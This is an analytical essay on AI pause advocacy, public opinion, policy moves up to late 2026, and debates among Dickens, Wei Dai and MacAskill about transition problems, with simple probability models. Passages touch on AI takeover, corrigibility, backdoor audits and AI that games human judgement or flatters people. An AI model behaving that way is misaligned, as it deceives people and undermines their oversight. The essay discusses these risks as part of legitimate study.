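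*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studies the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, where industry witnesses spoke of AI as unstoppable. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of calls to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." The study attributes his remark to a belief in technological inevitability.

This comes close to showing the mechanism at work in someone whose support would have mattered. But a transcript cannot show whether the witnesses had persuaded Blumenthal or he had simply counted the likely votes. He still wanted Congress to act, and in September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for advanced AI. Belief in inevitability may therefore weaken support for a pause without weakening support for regulation.

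### Max Tegmark's two camps

In October 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, divided the AI safety community into two camps by their attitude to inevitability. People in Camp A, "race to superintelligence safely", typically say that superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, China or a lack of regulation, so their own company or country had better build it first. People in Camp B, "don't race to superintelligence", say that racing is bad because it leads to uncontrollable AI, tyranny or extinction. Tegmark added that Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to prefer binding safety standards.

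Someone reposted Tegmark on the Effective Altruism Forum and concluded "with dismay" that the bulk of effective altruism was in Camp A, at least by money, power and influence. A reader answered with an earlier poll of 39 forum users, in which 13% wanted AGI never to be built, 26% wanted some form of pause at once, and another 21% wanted a pause if a particular event occurred or threshold was reached. Only 5%, or about two people, wanted to speed up AI in a safe American laboratory. The reposter replied that no large donor or staff member of the movement's main organisations had voted. Both could be right. The poll is tiny, but it suggests that ordinary members of the movement were more open to a pause than you would guess from its leading institutions.

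Several people objected that the division into two camps misdescribed their views. One wanted to pursue global coordination while investing in safety in case coordination failed, and thought a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone. Another agreed with both camps, thinking that nobody should race and that the race is extremely hard to stop. A reader at OpenAI opposed a ban for reasons unrelated to inevitability. He thought nobody had defined superintelligence well enough to outlaw it and that a ban would drive the work into secrecy. Tegmark thought political will has to come first and experts can settle the legal wording afterwards.

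The essay *Plan 1 and Plan 2* distinguishes two kinds of work. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build aligned superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make the transition go well even if the world is locked in a race. A person can work on one and want the other to succeed. AGI preparedness belongs mostly to Plan 2, so working on it doesn't require opposing Plan 1.

This is the better division for judging preparedness advocates, because it separates what people work on from what they would support. The essay adds that a plan that would be good if it worked is not a bad plan just because it is unlikely to work. Many people still seem reluctant to say publicly that Plan 1 would be good. The essay attributes some of this reluctance to conformity, since people who work on Plan 2 in good faith often share a community with people who want to build superintelligence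 for status. It warns that asking everyone which side they are on could push the two groups closer together.

One critic in the essay's discussion doubted that the plans are so compatible, because people who are not trying to stop the race may want their own side to go faster. The critic also thought most of the relevant power belongs to people who do not sincerely support either plan. Both objections apply better to AI companies than to researchers at Forethought, who do not build frontier models.

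Tegmark found a practical answer to the threshold problem while collecting signatures for a statement against superintelligence. An employee of a top AI company told him that he would sign if he did not fear the effect on his career. Tegmark invited people in that position to tell him privately how many of their colleagues would have to sign before they did. Knowing these thresholds, he could find out whether enough people were willing to sign before any of them took a risk.

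### Pause and ban proposals up to December 2026

The Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Tegmark offered the statement to the chief executives of all the American frontier AI companies, and none signed. A statement requires little of its signatories and binds nobody, but the response to this one shows that open support for a ban had spread well beyond a few campaign groups and had not reached the executives who could halt development themselves.

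Public opinion is more favourable to stopping. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the institute released with the statement, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. An organisation campaigning for a ban commissioned the survey, so the wording may be slanted, but other polls also find unease. The Institute for Family Studies' *the artificial politics of artificial intelligence* reports that 36% of American voters see AI as a big threat, 35% find it concerning and 8% find it exciting. In October 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC titled its results *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

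People who are uneasy about AI may not support a halt. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans oppose new data centres in their area and 21% support them, but this opposition may reflect concern about energy bills as much as fear of AGI. Many people also answer survey questions about AI without understanding it well. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that the public lacked a good grasp of what AI is, so the researchers ran a pilot survey of 250 people to settle on a definition before starting their experiments.

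The more serious problem for the claim about inevitability is that these figures show what people want or fear, not what they expect others to do. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to test whether perceived risk, trust in AI, and trust in governments and companies predict support for slowing AI and for banning some advanced AI. It does not include people's expectations about whether a ban can succeed as a predictor. Granovetter thought threshold models were most useful where average preferences clearly favour an action but nobody takes it. American opinion on superintelligence looks rather like such a case.

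In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). By early December, Congress had not passed it, and Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The Act shows that some elected politicians are now willing to go first in backing a halt. Casar's narrower priority suggests that he does not expect enough colleagues to support the full ban. Even if the Act passed, it would not bind China.

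The White House has opted for a voluntary accord, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). None of these measures requires a company to stop training models. Outside auditors could be useful in a later pause, because each company would want proof that the others had stopped. But politicians can also cite the accord in response when campaigners ask for more, and for now it makes an American halt look possible but not close.

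Some of the pressure to stop comes from inside the companies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others said that training should stop. OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back. Withholding a model does not halt development, because the company can still train the next one and use the withheld model to help. But these employees would be hard to dismiss as cranks, because they know the systems. If those who want training to stop said so under their own names, they could be the early followers who are missing from the ten-person example after one threshold changes.

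There is also more support for building the means to slow down. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes a letter calling for government support for an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The project's AI 2040 plan has countries coordinate before any of them seriously regulates AI at home, but *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be good to start with domestic regulation, which would let American politicians act without waiting for China.

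None of this makes a halt likely soon. No government that hosts a leading AI company has adopted one as policy, and the companies' leaders accept at most a slower pace. But the flat claim that nobody can slow AI down has become hard to defend, since some of the people in charge of building it now say it must be slowed.

### Experiments on inevitability messages

Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing support for a halt between people told that AGI is inevitable and people told that it is a choice. The closest experiments test which dangers move people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports message tests with 1,063 respondents, in which risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. These results can help campaigners choose which dangers to mention, but they don't show whether calling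 AGI inevitable weakens support for stopping it.

The missing experiment would have to test whether hearing that AGI is inevitable lowers people's estimate of how many others would back a halt, and whether that lower estimate then reduces their own support. Either effect could fail to appear, since people who feel strongly may support a halt whatever they expect of others, and some may react to talk of inevitability by demanding stricter rules. A survey of the general public would also miss the people who matter most in the threshold model, such as legislators and AI researchers who would be second or third to back a halt.

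Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest that events can change what people find believable. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes a first round in which the script referred to Musk, Altman and Amodei, and participants treated warnings about future AI as conjecture. After the full extent of the Hugging Face incident came to light, the researchers replaced the references to the three men with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizeable persuasive effect and says that participants no longer thought the "future problems" implausible. The size of the effect is uncertain, because focus groups are small and the two rounds were not a controlled comparison. The findings also concern belief in the danger, and a person can believe in the danger while still thinking that nobody will stop it.

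## Can the transition problems be solved without a long pause?

Wei Dai and Michael Dickens argue that the transition problems are reason enough to want a pause, even for someone who expects AI companies to solve alignment. Several of these problems may take decades to solve, while superintelligence may be only years away. Preparedness advocates who accept both estimates can't reach their goals by research alone, however well they fund it, so they should want a pause at least as much as people who fear only takeover.

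Whether this is right depends on how much time the problems need, whether people would spend a pause working on them, and whether society could leave the problems to an aligned superintelligence, which would make the extra time unnecessary.

### Wei Dai's three cases

Wei Dai argued in the comments on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that without a long pause, perhaps of several decades, society would probably fail to reduce at least one transition problem to an acceptable level.

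He wrote that AI welfare may depend on a good understanding of consciousness. An AI that has learned from human writing can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any, so its own reports are weak evidence. Evidence about its internal workings helps only if we know which processes produce experience, and philosophers still disagree about that. Mistakes in either direction could be harmful. Developers might run billions of suffering systems, or people might give votes and property to machines that feel nothing.

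But many countries restrict cruelty to animals without an agreed theory of consciousness, and governments could be similarly cautious about AI. That could reduce the risk a good deal without removing it. Even the selective bans on digital minds that Moorhouse and MacAskill would consider require a rough idea of what makes a mind capable of suffering, and a very broad ban might cover most useful AI.

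Wei Dai also suspects that AGI, or the economy that follows it, may favour concentrated power and "defy any good solutions". Workers have bargaining power today because employers need their labour and governments need their taxes. If AI does the work, the income goes to whoever owns the computing hardware, who can spend it on more hardware.

This case supports a pause less strongly than the one about consciousness. If AGI makes concentrated power unavoidable, thirty years of study will only confirm it, and the right conclusion is that AGI should never be built. A pause helps if there is a remedy that takes a long time to arrange, such as constitutional limits on automated armies or widely shared ownership of AI.

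Wei Dai's remaining case is persuasion. Defending people against manipulation by AI may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how to tell good reasoning from bad. A filter against manipulation has to block bad arguments that people find convincing and let through good ones that they find unwelcome. Experiments can often test claims about chemistry, but only human judgement can test claims about what people owe to digital minds, and a manipulator exploits that judgement. Wei Dai thought solving metaphilosophy might take at least several decades, judging by related fields such as metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics.

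Much AI persuasion will be cruder than that, and the defences can be cruder too. A voter doesn't need metaphilosophy to learn that a thousand messages came from one sender. The hard version of the problem becomes urgent when people start to settle moral questions on the advice of AI systems that argue better than they do.

MacAskill questioned Wei Dai's standard, which was that the problems should be solved or reduced to an acceptable level. He preferred to ask how much good an effort is likely to do. For example, developers could agree that their AI systems will obey the law, and auditors could check models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that somebody has planted. Both measures make a coup harder, though not impossible, and neither needs a pause. He also expects even a short delay to be worth a lot.

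His reply works well for coups, because halving the chance of a coup is a large gain. It works less well for consciousness, because researchers who get halfway to a theory may still be unable to say which AI systems suffer. Most of the benefit would then come only when the theory is complete.

### Many problems and little time

Dickens generalizes the argument in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, from November 2025. He observes that most research agendas on the transition problems assume the answer is more research. He thinks this will fail if AI transforms the world within a decade. Researchers on these problems can't tell how much progress they have made or how much work remains. He points to similar philosophical problems that have seen "depressingly little progress" in 300 years, and he doesn't expect much in the next ten.

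His spring 2026 essay, *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, puts more weight on the number of problems. He lists eight, five of which overlap with those that Forethought and MacAskill list: misuse, AI welfare, vast suffering caused by conflict, gradual disempowerment and concentration of power. The other three are AI that disregards animals, permanent mass unemployment and moral error.

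Solving one of these eight problems leaves the other seven, and Dickens thinks failing to solve even one could make the future catastrophically bad. A moratorium on superintelligence would give people more time to work on all eight, and on alignment.

The number of problems matters, as some invented figures show. Suppose each of the eight problems has an 80% chance of turning out well, independently of the others. The chance that all eight turn out well is then about 17%. Solving one problem completely would raise that only to 21%, while a pause that improved the odds on every problem from 80% to 90% would raise it to 43%.

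The advantage of a pause would be smaller if the problems are linked. A country with honest courts and a competent government would probably handle several of them well, while a dictator might mishandle most of them. Some of the eight problems may also be versions of others. One commenter on MacAskill's essay considered gradual disempowerment coherent but very unlikely, because it requires AI systems to remain imperfectly aligned for a long time. The commenter expected them either to seize power or to serve their owners almost perfectly. That would leave AI takeover and concentration of power, which people have to deal with anyway.

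Dickens also sets a high bar for success. He counts a problem as existential if it could permanently destroy most of the future's potential flourishing. By that measure, even a world without poverty or disease could be a catastrophe if it fell far short of what was possible. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of April 2026, Moorhouse wrote that a future could achieve only a tiny fraction of its potential and still be radically better than the present. He warned that describing such a future as a fraction makes it sound barren, although its joy and freedom would be real. People who mainly want to avoid terrible futures will therefore find fewer problems on Dickens's list where failure would be disastrous. For example, permanent mass unemployment might be quite pleasant if everyone shared the wealth.

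Dickens thinks the transition problems are in one respect a better reason to pause than alignment is. AI companies care about alignment and are working on it, so an optimist can hope they will succeed in time. In November 2025 he said they were ignoring the transition problems, apart from what he called a weak effort by Anthropic on a few, such as AI welfare. This is a good argument against relying on the companies to solve these problems. However, governments have their own reasons to care about coups and unemployment, though they may act too late.

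MacAskill accepts that work on the transition problems is less valuable if AGI is only about three years away, and argues that it is more valuable if AGI takes longer or arrives gradually. But three years is also very little time to negotiate a worldwide pause. Short timelines therefore favour pause advocacy only if campaigners can work faster than researchers. They might, since public opinion and government policy can change quickly after a shock, and philosophy rarely progresses that quickly.

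### Dickens's doubts about a pause

Dickens admits that a global pause would be hard to achieve and that a partial one might be worse than none. He claims that a global pause would still be easier than solving every transition problem, but a pause solves none of those problems by itself. A fair comparison would weigh achieving a pause and then solving the problems against solving as many as possible without one. Incomplete success at either would also be worth something.

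One commenter on the spring 2026 essay offered some evidence that a pause is attainable. The commenter, who had no background in AI research or politics, was in Washington to ask the offices of Arizona's two senators to support a global ban on superintelligence, and reported that more than 50 other people were doing the same for their own states. The commenter's representative in Congress already quietly supported a ban, and a state legislator had introduced an AI transparency bill at the commenter's request. One volunteer's account is weak evidence about the chances of a treaty, but it suggests that some politicians are more sympathetic than their public statements show, as one would expect if they are waiting for others to go first.

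Dickens's other doubt is a bigger problem for his argument. People mostly don't care about AI welfare, wild animal suffering, or simulated people whom AIs might torture for strategic reasons, so even a thirty-year pause might bring no progress on these problems. He notes that factory farming continues even though almost all moral philosophers agree it is wrong.

A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* suggested that people could use a pause to work on metaphilosophy and on making AI better at moral reasoning. They could also persuade AI companies to consider building AIs that want to do good but are unsure what good is, and study how to make such AIs safe for humans. Spreading these ideas would mean more people were working on them when development resumed. A few hundred specialists could do most of this even if the public took no interest. They would still have to get companies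 or governments to use their results, and a pause might make that harder by reducing the sense of urgency.

A long pause would also have drawbacks. Another commenter on Dickens's spring essay feared that a pause would hold back technology in general, including technology that humanity needs to survive dangers unrelated to AI. MIRI's proposal to let work on narrow AI continue partly addresses this concern, but narrow AI would not replace everything that more general systems could contribute over several decades.

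Even someone who agrees with Dickens may have good reasons to work on something other than a pause. The forum user Tax Geek, who researches inequality and concentration of power, wanted a global pause but had no idea how to help bring one about, and could at least think of some ways to reduce the inequality. People who care about the transition problems may therefore be right both to want a pause and to continue their research. In that case, Dickens's argument gives them a reason to say publicly that they want one.

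In November 2025 Dickens also conceded that an aligned superintelligence might handle the transition problems better than humans would, even if nobody had built it for that purpose. By spring 2026 he was arguing that society could not leave the problems until such a system existed.

### Leaving the problems to an aligned superintelligence

The forum user calebp, replying to *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, didn't understand why AI would fail to solve these problems. Calebp argued that if humans can make progress on them, human-level AI can too, and that a superintelligence would be better at philosophy than today's humans almost by definition. Calebp was not very worried that an aligned superintelligence would be too weak at philosophy to help.

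Dickens thinks it will be hard to train AI systems to do this work, because developers improve them by grading their output and nobody knows how to grade the best philosophy. Experts can tell that Kant is better than an undergraduate, but he doubts that they can tell whether Kant is better than Hume, and he thinks the transition problems require better work than either of them produced. Moorhouse partly shares this worry. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, he wrote that skills are much easier to train when many questions have uncontroversial right answers, which moral reasoning lacks. AI systems might learn to imitate moral reasoning while mostly telling people what they want to hear.

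An AI could count as superintelligent because it is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, yet still be mediocre at moral philosophy. But calebp's point has some force, because current human philosophy is a low standard to beat, and Dickens himself thinks humans have made little progress. Good philosophy would also not be enough because, as with factory farming, somebody has to act on the conclusions. An AI that does what people want may continue a practice it could show to be wrong.

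In *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, Dickens argues that an aligned superintelligence, even one that is excellent at philosophy, must either have locked-in values or be corrigible. A corrigible AI obeys the people in charge of it and lets them change its goals.

If an AGI's values are locked in, people have to get moral philosophy right before they build it, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. Dickens thinks the best option might be coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have AI do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. He says no AI developer is working on how to do that. MacAskill also sees the danger in fixing values early. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview recorded in February 2026, warns of "baking in errors we can't yet see".

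It would also be hard to agree on which values to lock in. Moorhouse describes two groups who both want to avoid catastrophe. One wants a future that remains recognisably human, while the other thinks the best future would be radically different from humanity today, perhaps with AI successors in charge. He thinks they might be able to compromise, but the same detailed set of permanent values could hardly satisfy both.

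Values can be fixed without settling every moral question. A commenter on MacAskill's essay described a simpler procedure that leaves many of these questions to individuals. Everyone would get a share of the universe's resources, could do almost anything with it, and could trade with others. But the commenter worried that ordinary people with godlike powers might reshape themselves and their share of the universe around more or less random values, which could be nearly as bad as a takeover. The commenter thought a pause was the best course.

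With a corrigible superintelligence, humanity would not have to settle ethics in advance. It could use the AI's help in a "Long Reflection", a period of working out what is good before doing anything irreversible. But whoever gets control of such an AI first could use it to take over the world, and if everyone has one, malicious people can do enormous harm. Dickens concludes that society must at least solve misuse and concentration of power before anyone builds superintelligence, and must find a way to avoid value lock-in without making either problem worse.

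This is a much shorter list than his original eight. If people could build a corrigible superintelligence and govern it well, most questions about animals and moral error could wait, and so could some about AI welfare. The case for a pause would then depend mainly on how long it takes to work out how to keep superintelligence out of the wrong hands, which may still be a very long time. One way to reduce the problem, discussed in the same interview with MacAskill, is for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence together, which would be safer than leaving it to any single actor.

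### An AI that only a legitimate process can change

A commenter on Dickens's spring essay called the choice between locked-in values and corrigibility a false dichotomy. An AI could refuse to help with power grabs and other terrible acts, yet let people change its values through a legitimate process that requires many parties to agree. This would let society correct the AI without letting a small group turn it into a weapon. The commenter thought such an AI might let humanity deal with the transition problems as they came up, without a pause.

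Dickens replied that a superintelligence either has some locked-in values or is fully corrigible. If even one value is locked in, people need to understand its consequences well, because they can never change it. He didn't think anyone knew how to build an AI that prevents power grabs but accepts correction in every other way. Even if researchers learned how to instil values and make AI corrigible, he expected they would still find it hard to choose permanent values that would not cause disaster later.

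Dickens drew on the work of Max Harms, who argues that pure corrigibility is a safer target than any set of values. If developers narrowly miss corrigibility, people can probably still repair the result, whereas narrowly missing a particular set of values could be catastrophic. Harms is mainly concerned with AI that kills everyone, but Dickens extends the point to a near miss that leaves humanity permanently in a bad or merely mediocre future.

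The dichotomy is less strict than Dickens makes it, because the process could also be allowed to change its own rules. Many constitutions include an amendment procedure that people can use to amend the procedure itself. Similarly, people could change every value in an AI built on this model. They would have to get the starting rule about who must agree and how right in advance, but that is a far smaller task than solving ethics.

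The task is still difficult. The AI would have to recognise bought or coerced votes, and it would need a rule about whether AI systems count among the parties. It would also have to avoid influencing the outcome itself. A commenter on *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* pointed out that a superintelligence could steer people's choice of values through tiny details in how it presents the options. The same commenter described a strict remedy from Vladimir Nesov, in which a choice of values is legitimate only if the person could have encountered the same options in a life without superintelligence or strong persuasion. Nobody has worked out how to apply such a test.

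The middle way therefore reduces what society has to solve before superintelligence, but society may still be unable to solve the rest in time. The commenter who proposed the middle way seems to agree, since they added that humanity should pause or at least slow down considerably anyway.

### Is only a power struggle left?

Another commenter on the spring essay thought Dickens was treating a political problem as a philosophical one. The commenter argued that in a conflict, an AI that acts freely on its owner's values will beat a corrigible AI, which has to keep checking with its owner, so owners will replace their corrigible AIs. On this view, if one AI is far enough ahead, it takes over and prevents rivals. If several are roughly equal, they agree to merge their goals and then behave like a single AI.

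The commenter defined alignment as doing what certain people would want if they knew all the facts and had thought carefully. An AI like this would solve every transition problem from those people's point of view. If they care about animals, the AI would too, and if they dislike unemployment or concentrated power, it would address those problems. People would still struggle over whose values go into the AI.

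Dickens found these steps fairly reasonable. He conceded that becoming a good person and then acquiring absolute power would solve every transition problem at once, a solution he had missed in his essay. But he saw basically no chance of good people winning the struggle for power, because he expected people who crave power to win it. He thought the result could be worse than extinction if the winners were vindictive and tortured their enemies, and the only way he knew to prevent this was not to build superintelligence. The commenter replied that the remaining problem was still very hard, like getting your preferred candidate elected president but with far higher stakes, and was sympathetic to the idea that solving it might require a pause.

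The argument depends heavily on its definition of alignment. An AI that knows what people would want after ideal reflection has already answered the moral questions that Dickens says are unsolved. Another commenter objected that a superintelligence might lack the philosophical competence to answer them, despite its other abilities. The problems would also disappear only from the winners' point of view. If the winners don't care about AI welfare, AI systems may suffer just as much as before.

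If the commenter is right about competition, the middle way is also at risk, because an AI that has to wait for many parties to agree is slower than a rival that doesn't. The middle way would be safe only if nobody else could build a faster AI, which probably requires a treaty. If the outcome depends on who holds power when superintelligence arrives, work on preventing coups becomes more important. A pause would give that work more time, but it could also strengthen whichever governments enforce it.

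### Would superintelligence make preparation irrelevant?

A commenter on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* who works at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, objected to MacAskill's agenda for a different reason. The commenter considered takeover much more likely than MacAskill does, but this objection, unlike Colbourn's, applies even if superintelligence is friendly. The commenter argued that the arrival of superintelligence almost necessarily means that humans "will no longer have our hands on the wheel", for good or ill, so work on democracy or AI character is useful only if it makes a friendly superintelligence more likely.

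The employee made an exception for research on whether animals might continue to suffer terribly in a future with superintelligence. This research would mostly be philosophy, such as checking whether coherent extrapolated volition would permit extremely bad outcomes. A reader asked why the exception didn't cover digital minds, and the employee explained that animals were part of a wider concern about suffering on a vast scale. Lightcone also works on AI for better reasoning and coordination, which is on MacAskill's list, but the employee does this work to make survival more likely rather than to improve the world afterwards.

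*The future will be weirder than that* applies similar reasoning to factory farming. It describes only two plausible futures. In one, AI progress slows down because it reaches a natural limit or civilisation chooses to stop. In the other, superintelligence makes the world radically strange, with digital minds and self-replicating space probes. If that is right, advocates who plan for a world with both transformative AI and ordinary factory farms are preparing for something that won't happen.

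One reader told the Lightcone employee that work on democracy, persuasion and coups was probably more useful than additional alignment research for getting through the intelligence explosion. The reader would have found the objection more convincing if they expected AI to become superhuman too suddenly to give useful help with coordination or defence beforehand, but they thought that expectation was misguided.

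People are still in control before superintelligence exists, and what they do then may determine who builds it and with what values. Moorhouse and MacAskill's example of a group that uses weaker AI to seize a country is consistent with the Lightcone employee's own view, since that group would later decide the superintelligence's goals. The objection is stronger against detailed plans for the economy or legal system of a world that already has superintelligence.

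The employee also expected the future to be either nearly as good as possible or nearly worthless, and gave little probability to losing more than 10% but less than 99.99% of its potential value. After talking to someone else, the employee decided that the 99.99% figure was "pretty crazy" and changed it to 90%. On this view, people who get a friendly superintelligence have already secured almost all of the future's potential value.

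Another commenter used arithmetic to show how much depends on that belief. Suppose there is a 90% chance of AI takeover, and a 90% chance that a world without takeover wastes most of its potential. The chance of a future close to the best possible is then 1%. Eliminating either danger raises it to 10%, but halving both raises it to about 30%. MacAskill was considering a milder case, in which takeover has a 90% chance and the other problems would halve the value of a future without takeover. Eliminating takeover would then raise the expected value of the future from 5% of the maximum to 50%, while halving both dangers would raise it to about 41%. He thought that halving both would probably still be easier than eliminating takeover.

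The Lightcone employee in effect assumes that almost nothing would be lost once a friendly superintelligence exists, so work on the other problems would add almost nothing. That is a strong claim about what a friendly superintelligence would do, and in the discussion the employee asserted that humans would lose control without arguing for it. Someone who accepts the claim has little reason to work on most of the problems on MacAskill's list, but has at least as much reason as Dickens to want a pause, because if people permanently lose their influence when superintelligence arrives, they have to get everything they care about right before then.

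## Calculating what extra time and preparation are worth

A one-year pause would be much easier to get than a twenty-year pause. If most of the benefit of pausing comes in the first year, preparedness advocates can ask for a short delay and put the rest of their effort into solving the problems. If most of it comes later, they need something like the long pause Wei Dai wants because he thinks the problems may take decades to solve. He and MacAskill disagreed about which is true in the comments on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, and both put their views in simple mathematical terms.

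### MacAskill's logarithmic model

MacAskill imagines an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone that lasts N months. He assumes that the value of lengthening it flattens out at least as quickly as the logarithm of N. If the value is logarithmic, every doubling is worth the same, so stretching the explosion from 6 months to 1 year is worth as much as stretching it from 10 years to 20. MacAskill considers the early doubling, which takes only six extra months, "way easier to achieve", and he suspects that it is also worth more.

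He thinks most problem-solving, especially research, has diminishing returns of this kind. He also expects particular gains from short pauses, because people would be less likely to be taken by surprise. And he points out that the benefits, unlike a logarithm, have an upper limit, because nobody can do better than solve a problem completely. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a curve with an upper limit must flatten eventually but can get steeper first, as an S-shaped curve does.

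The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives a better reason to use a logarithm. Suppose a problem takes a fixed amount of work, but nobody knows how much, even to within a factor of ten. It is then reasonable to give each order of magnitude the same probability. If the problem takes between x and y units of work, the chance of success after z units is log(z/x) / log(y/x).

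Suppose a problem needs between 1 and 1,000 months of steady work, and each doubling within that range is equally likely to contain the solution. The chance of solving it is 26% after six months, 36% after a year, 69% after ten years and 79% after twenty. Both of MacAskill's doublings, from six months to a year and from ten years to twenty, therefore add ten percentage points. But logarithmic returns are no reason to end a long pause that has not yet succeeded. If ten years pass without a solution, the low estimates of difficulty are ruled out, and the chance of success in the next ten years is 33%.

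The formula fails when part of the work takes a known minimum time. If a treaty takes three years to ratify, extending the intelligence explosion from six months to a year does nothing to get it ratified in time. The formula also works only if a solution exists. Wei Dai fears that concentration of power may have none, and someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of no solution should halve all the figures.

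Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* extends the argument to whole fields of research. He assumes that a field contains many different problems, that their difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude, and that hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones. Each doubling of effort then brings roughly the same benefit, except near the beginning and end of a field. This holds fairly well whether researchers choose the best problems first or work on all of them at once. In *Part 4* (2015) of the same series, he finds support in data on drug approvals, industrial costs and the history of research.

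That is decent evidence for MacAskill's claim about research in general. But in these fields each advance adds its own benefit, so a new heart drug is useful even if nobody finds one for dementia.

### Wei Dai's four problems

Wei Dai replied that his case for a long pause does not logically depend on the shape of the curve, but he gave three reasons why later years might be worth more than MacAskill allows. One is that a nearly ideal future may require solving several problems, and failing at any one of them could lose most of the value.

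As an example, he offered f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10) for the chance of solving a problem given a pause of x years. Without a pause, each problem has a 50% chance of going unsolved, and every decade of pause halves that chance. If four such problems are independent, the chance of solving them all is f^4.

| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four | Points the last decade added for all four |
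|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% | |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% | 25 |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% | 27 |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% | 19 |

The second decade adds half as much as the first for a single problem, but slightly more than the first for all four together.

Progress on one problem counts only if people also solve the others. Let r be the chance of failure on each of N problems. An extra year lowers r by an amount proportional to r, so each year lowers it by less than the year before. But as r falls, the chance of solving the other N − 1 problems, (1 − r)^(N − 1), rises. The value of an extra year is proportional to the product of r and this chance, r(1 − r)^(N − 1), which is largest when r = 1/N.

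Returns therefore rise only while each problem's chance of failure exceeds 1/N. With four problems, that threshold is 25%, which Wei Dai's function reaches at year 10. The years just after that are still worth more than the earliest ones, so the second decade is worth more than the first. With eight problems, the number on Dickens's list, returns would rise until year 20, and the chance of solving all eight would go from 0.4% at the start to 10% after one decade, 34% after two and 60% after three. If there were four problems and each started with only a 20% chance of failure, returns would fall from the start.

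### Which of them is right about short pauses?

Wei Dai's example differs from MacAskill's model by requiring success on every problem and by replacing the logarithm with slow, steady progress on each one. The next table separates these two changes, using the earlier problem of 1 to 1,000 months for the logarithmic rows. The figures are percentage-point increases in the chance of success.

| What people have to solve | From 6 months to 1 year | From 10 to 20 years |
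|---|---|---|
| One problem, logarithmic progress | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Four problems, logarithmic progress | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| One problem, failure halves each decade | 1.6 | 12.5 |
| Four problems, failure halves each decade | 1.0 | 27.0 |

Either change alone makes the later doubling much more valuable than the early one. MacAskill's equality between them holds only in the top row.

His practical advice is harder to overturn, because the later doubling also takes twenty times as long. With four problems and logarithmic progress, the extra decade is worth about 14 times as much as the extra six months, so the six months are still the better target if the decade is more than 14 times as hard to get. With Wei Dai's own function, the ratio is 28. A worldwide ten-year extension could easily be that much harder to get than a six-month delay, though nobody has a good way to measure the difference.

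They also disagree about what counts as success. With Wei Dai's function, the expected number of solved problems rises from 2 to 3, then to 3.5 and 3.75, so each decade adds half as much as the one before. MacAskill is right about diminishing returns if every solved problem is valuable by itself, but Wei Dai is right that returns can rise if one failure ruins everything else. Some failures, such as a permanent dictatorship, probably would ruin everything else, while others would do limited damage. MacAskill can't dismiss the multiplication altogether, since his own *Better Futures* (2025) has a section called "Value as the product of factors".

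The calculation also assumes that the four problems are independent. If they were always solved or left unsolved together, the chance of solving all four would be f instead of f^4, and the rising returns would disappear.

Wei Dai's other reasons are harder to quantify. He thinks people could use a long pause to enhance human intelligence, and that each enhanced generation would speed up the work as it grew up. Children born at the start would need about twenty years to contribute much, so a short pause would bring almost none of this benefit. The benefit also depends on the technology working and the public accepting it.

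He also suggests that humanity might reach a threshold where it is rational and coordinated enough to make a nearly optimal decision about AI, such as pausing until the overall risk was acceptable. The last bit of progress before that threshold would be enormously valuable. But nobody knows where the threshold lies, and when the probability is spread over many possible positions, expected value rises gradually with progress, as in the Global Priorities Project's model, instead of jumping at one point. A society that agreed to a thirty-year pause might also have passed the threshold already.

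MacAskill would rather make better use of the time available. Developers could train AI to work on these problems sooner, and governments could arrange for the people in charge to hear the results. Wei Dai answered that AI systems may find it easier to game human judgement than to make real progress on questions that only human judgement can test. But he later added that AI might speed up philosophy and strategy more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. If AI did ten years of this work in one year, a one-year pause would raise the chance of solving all four problems from 6% to 32%.

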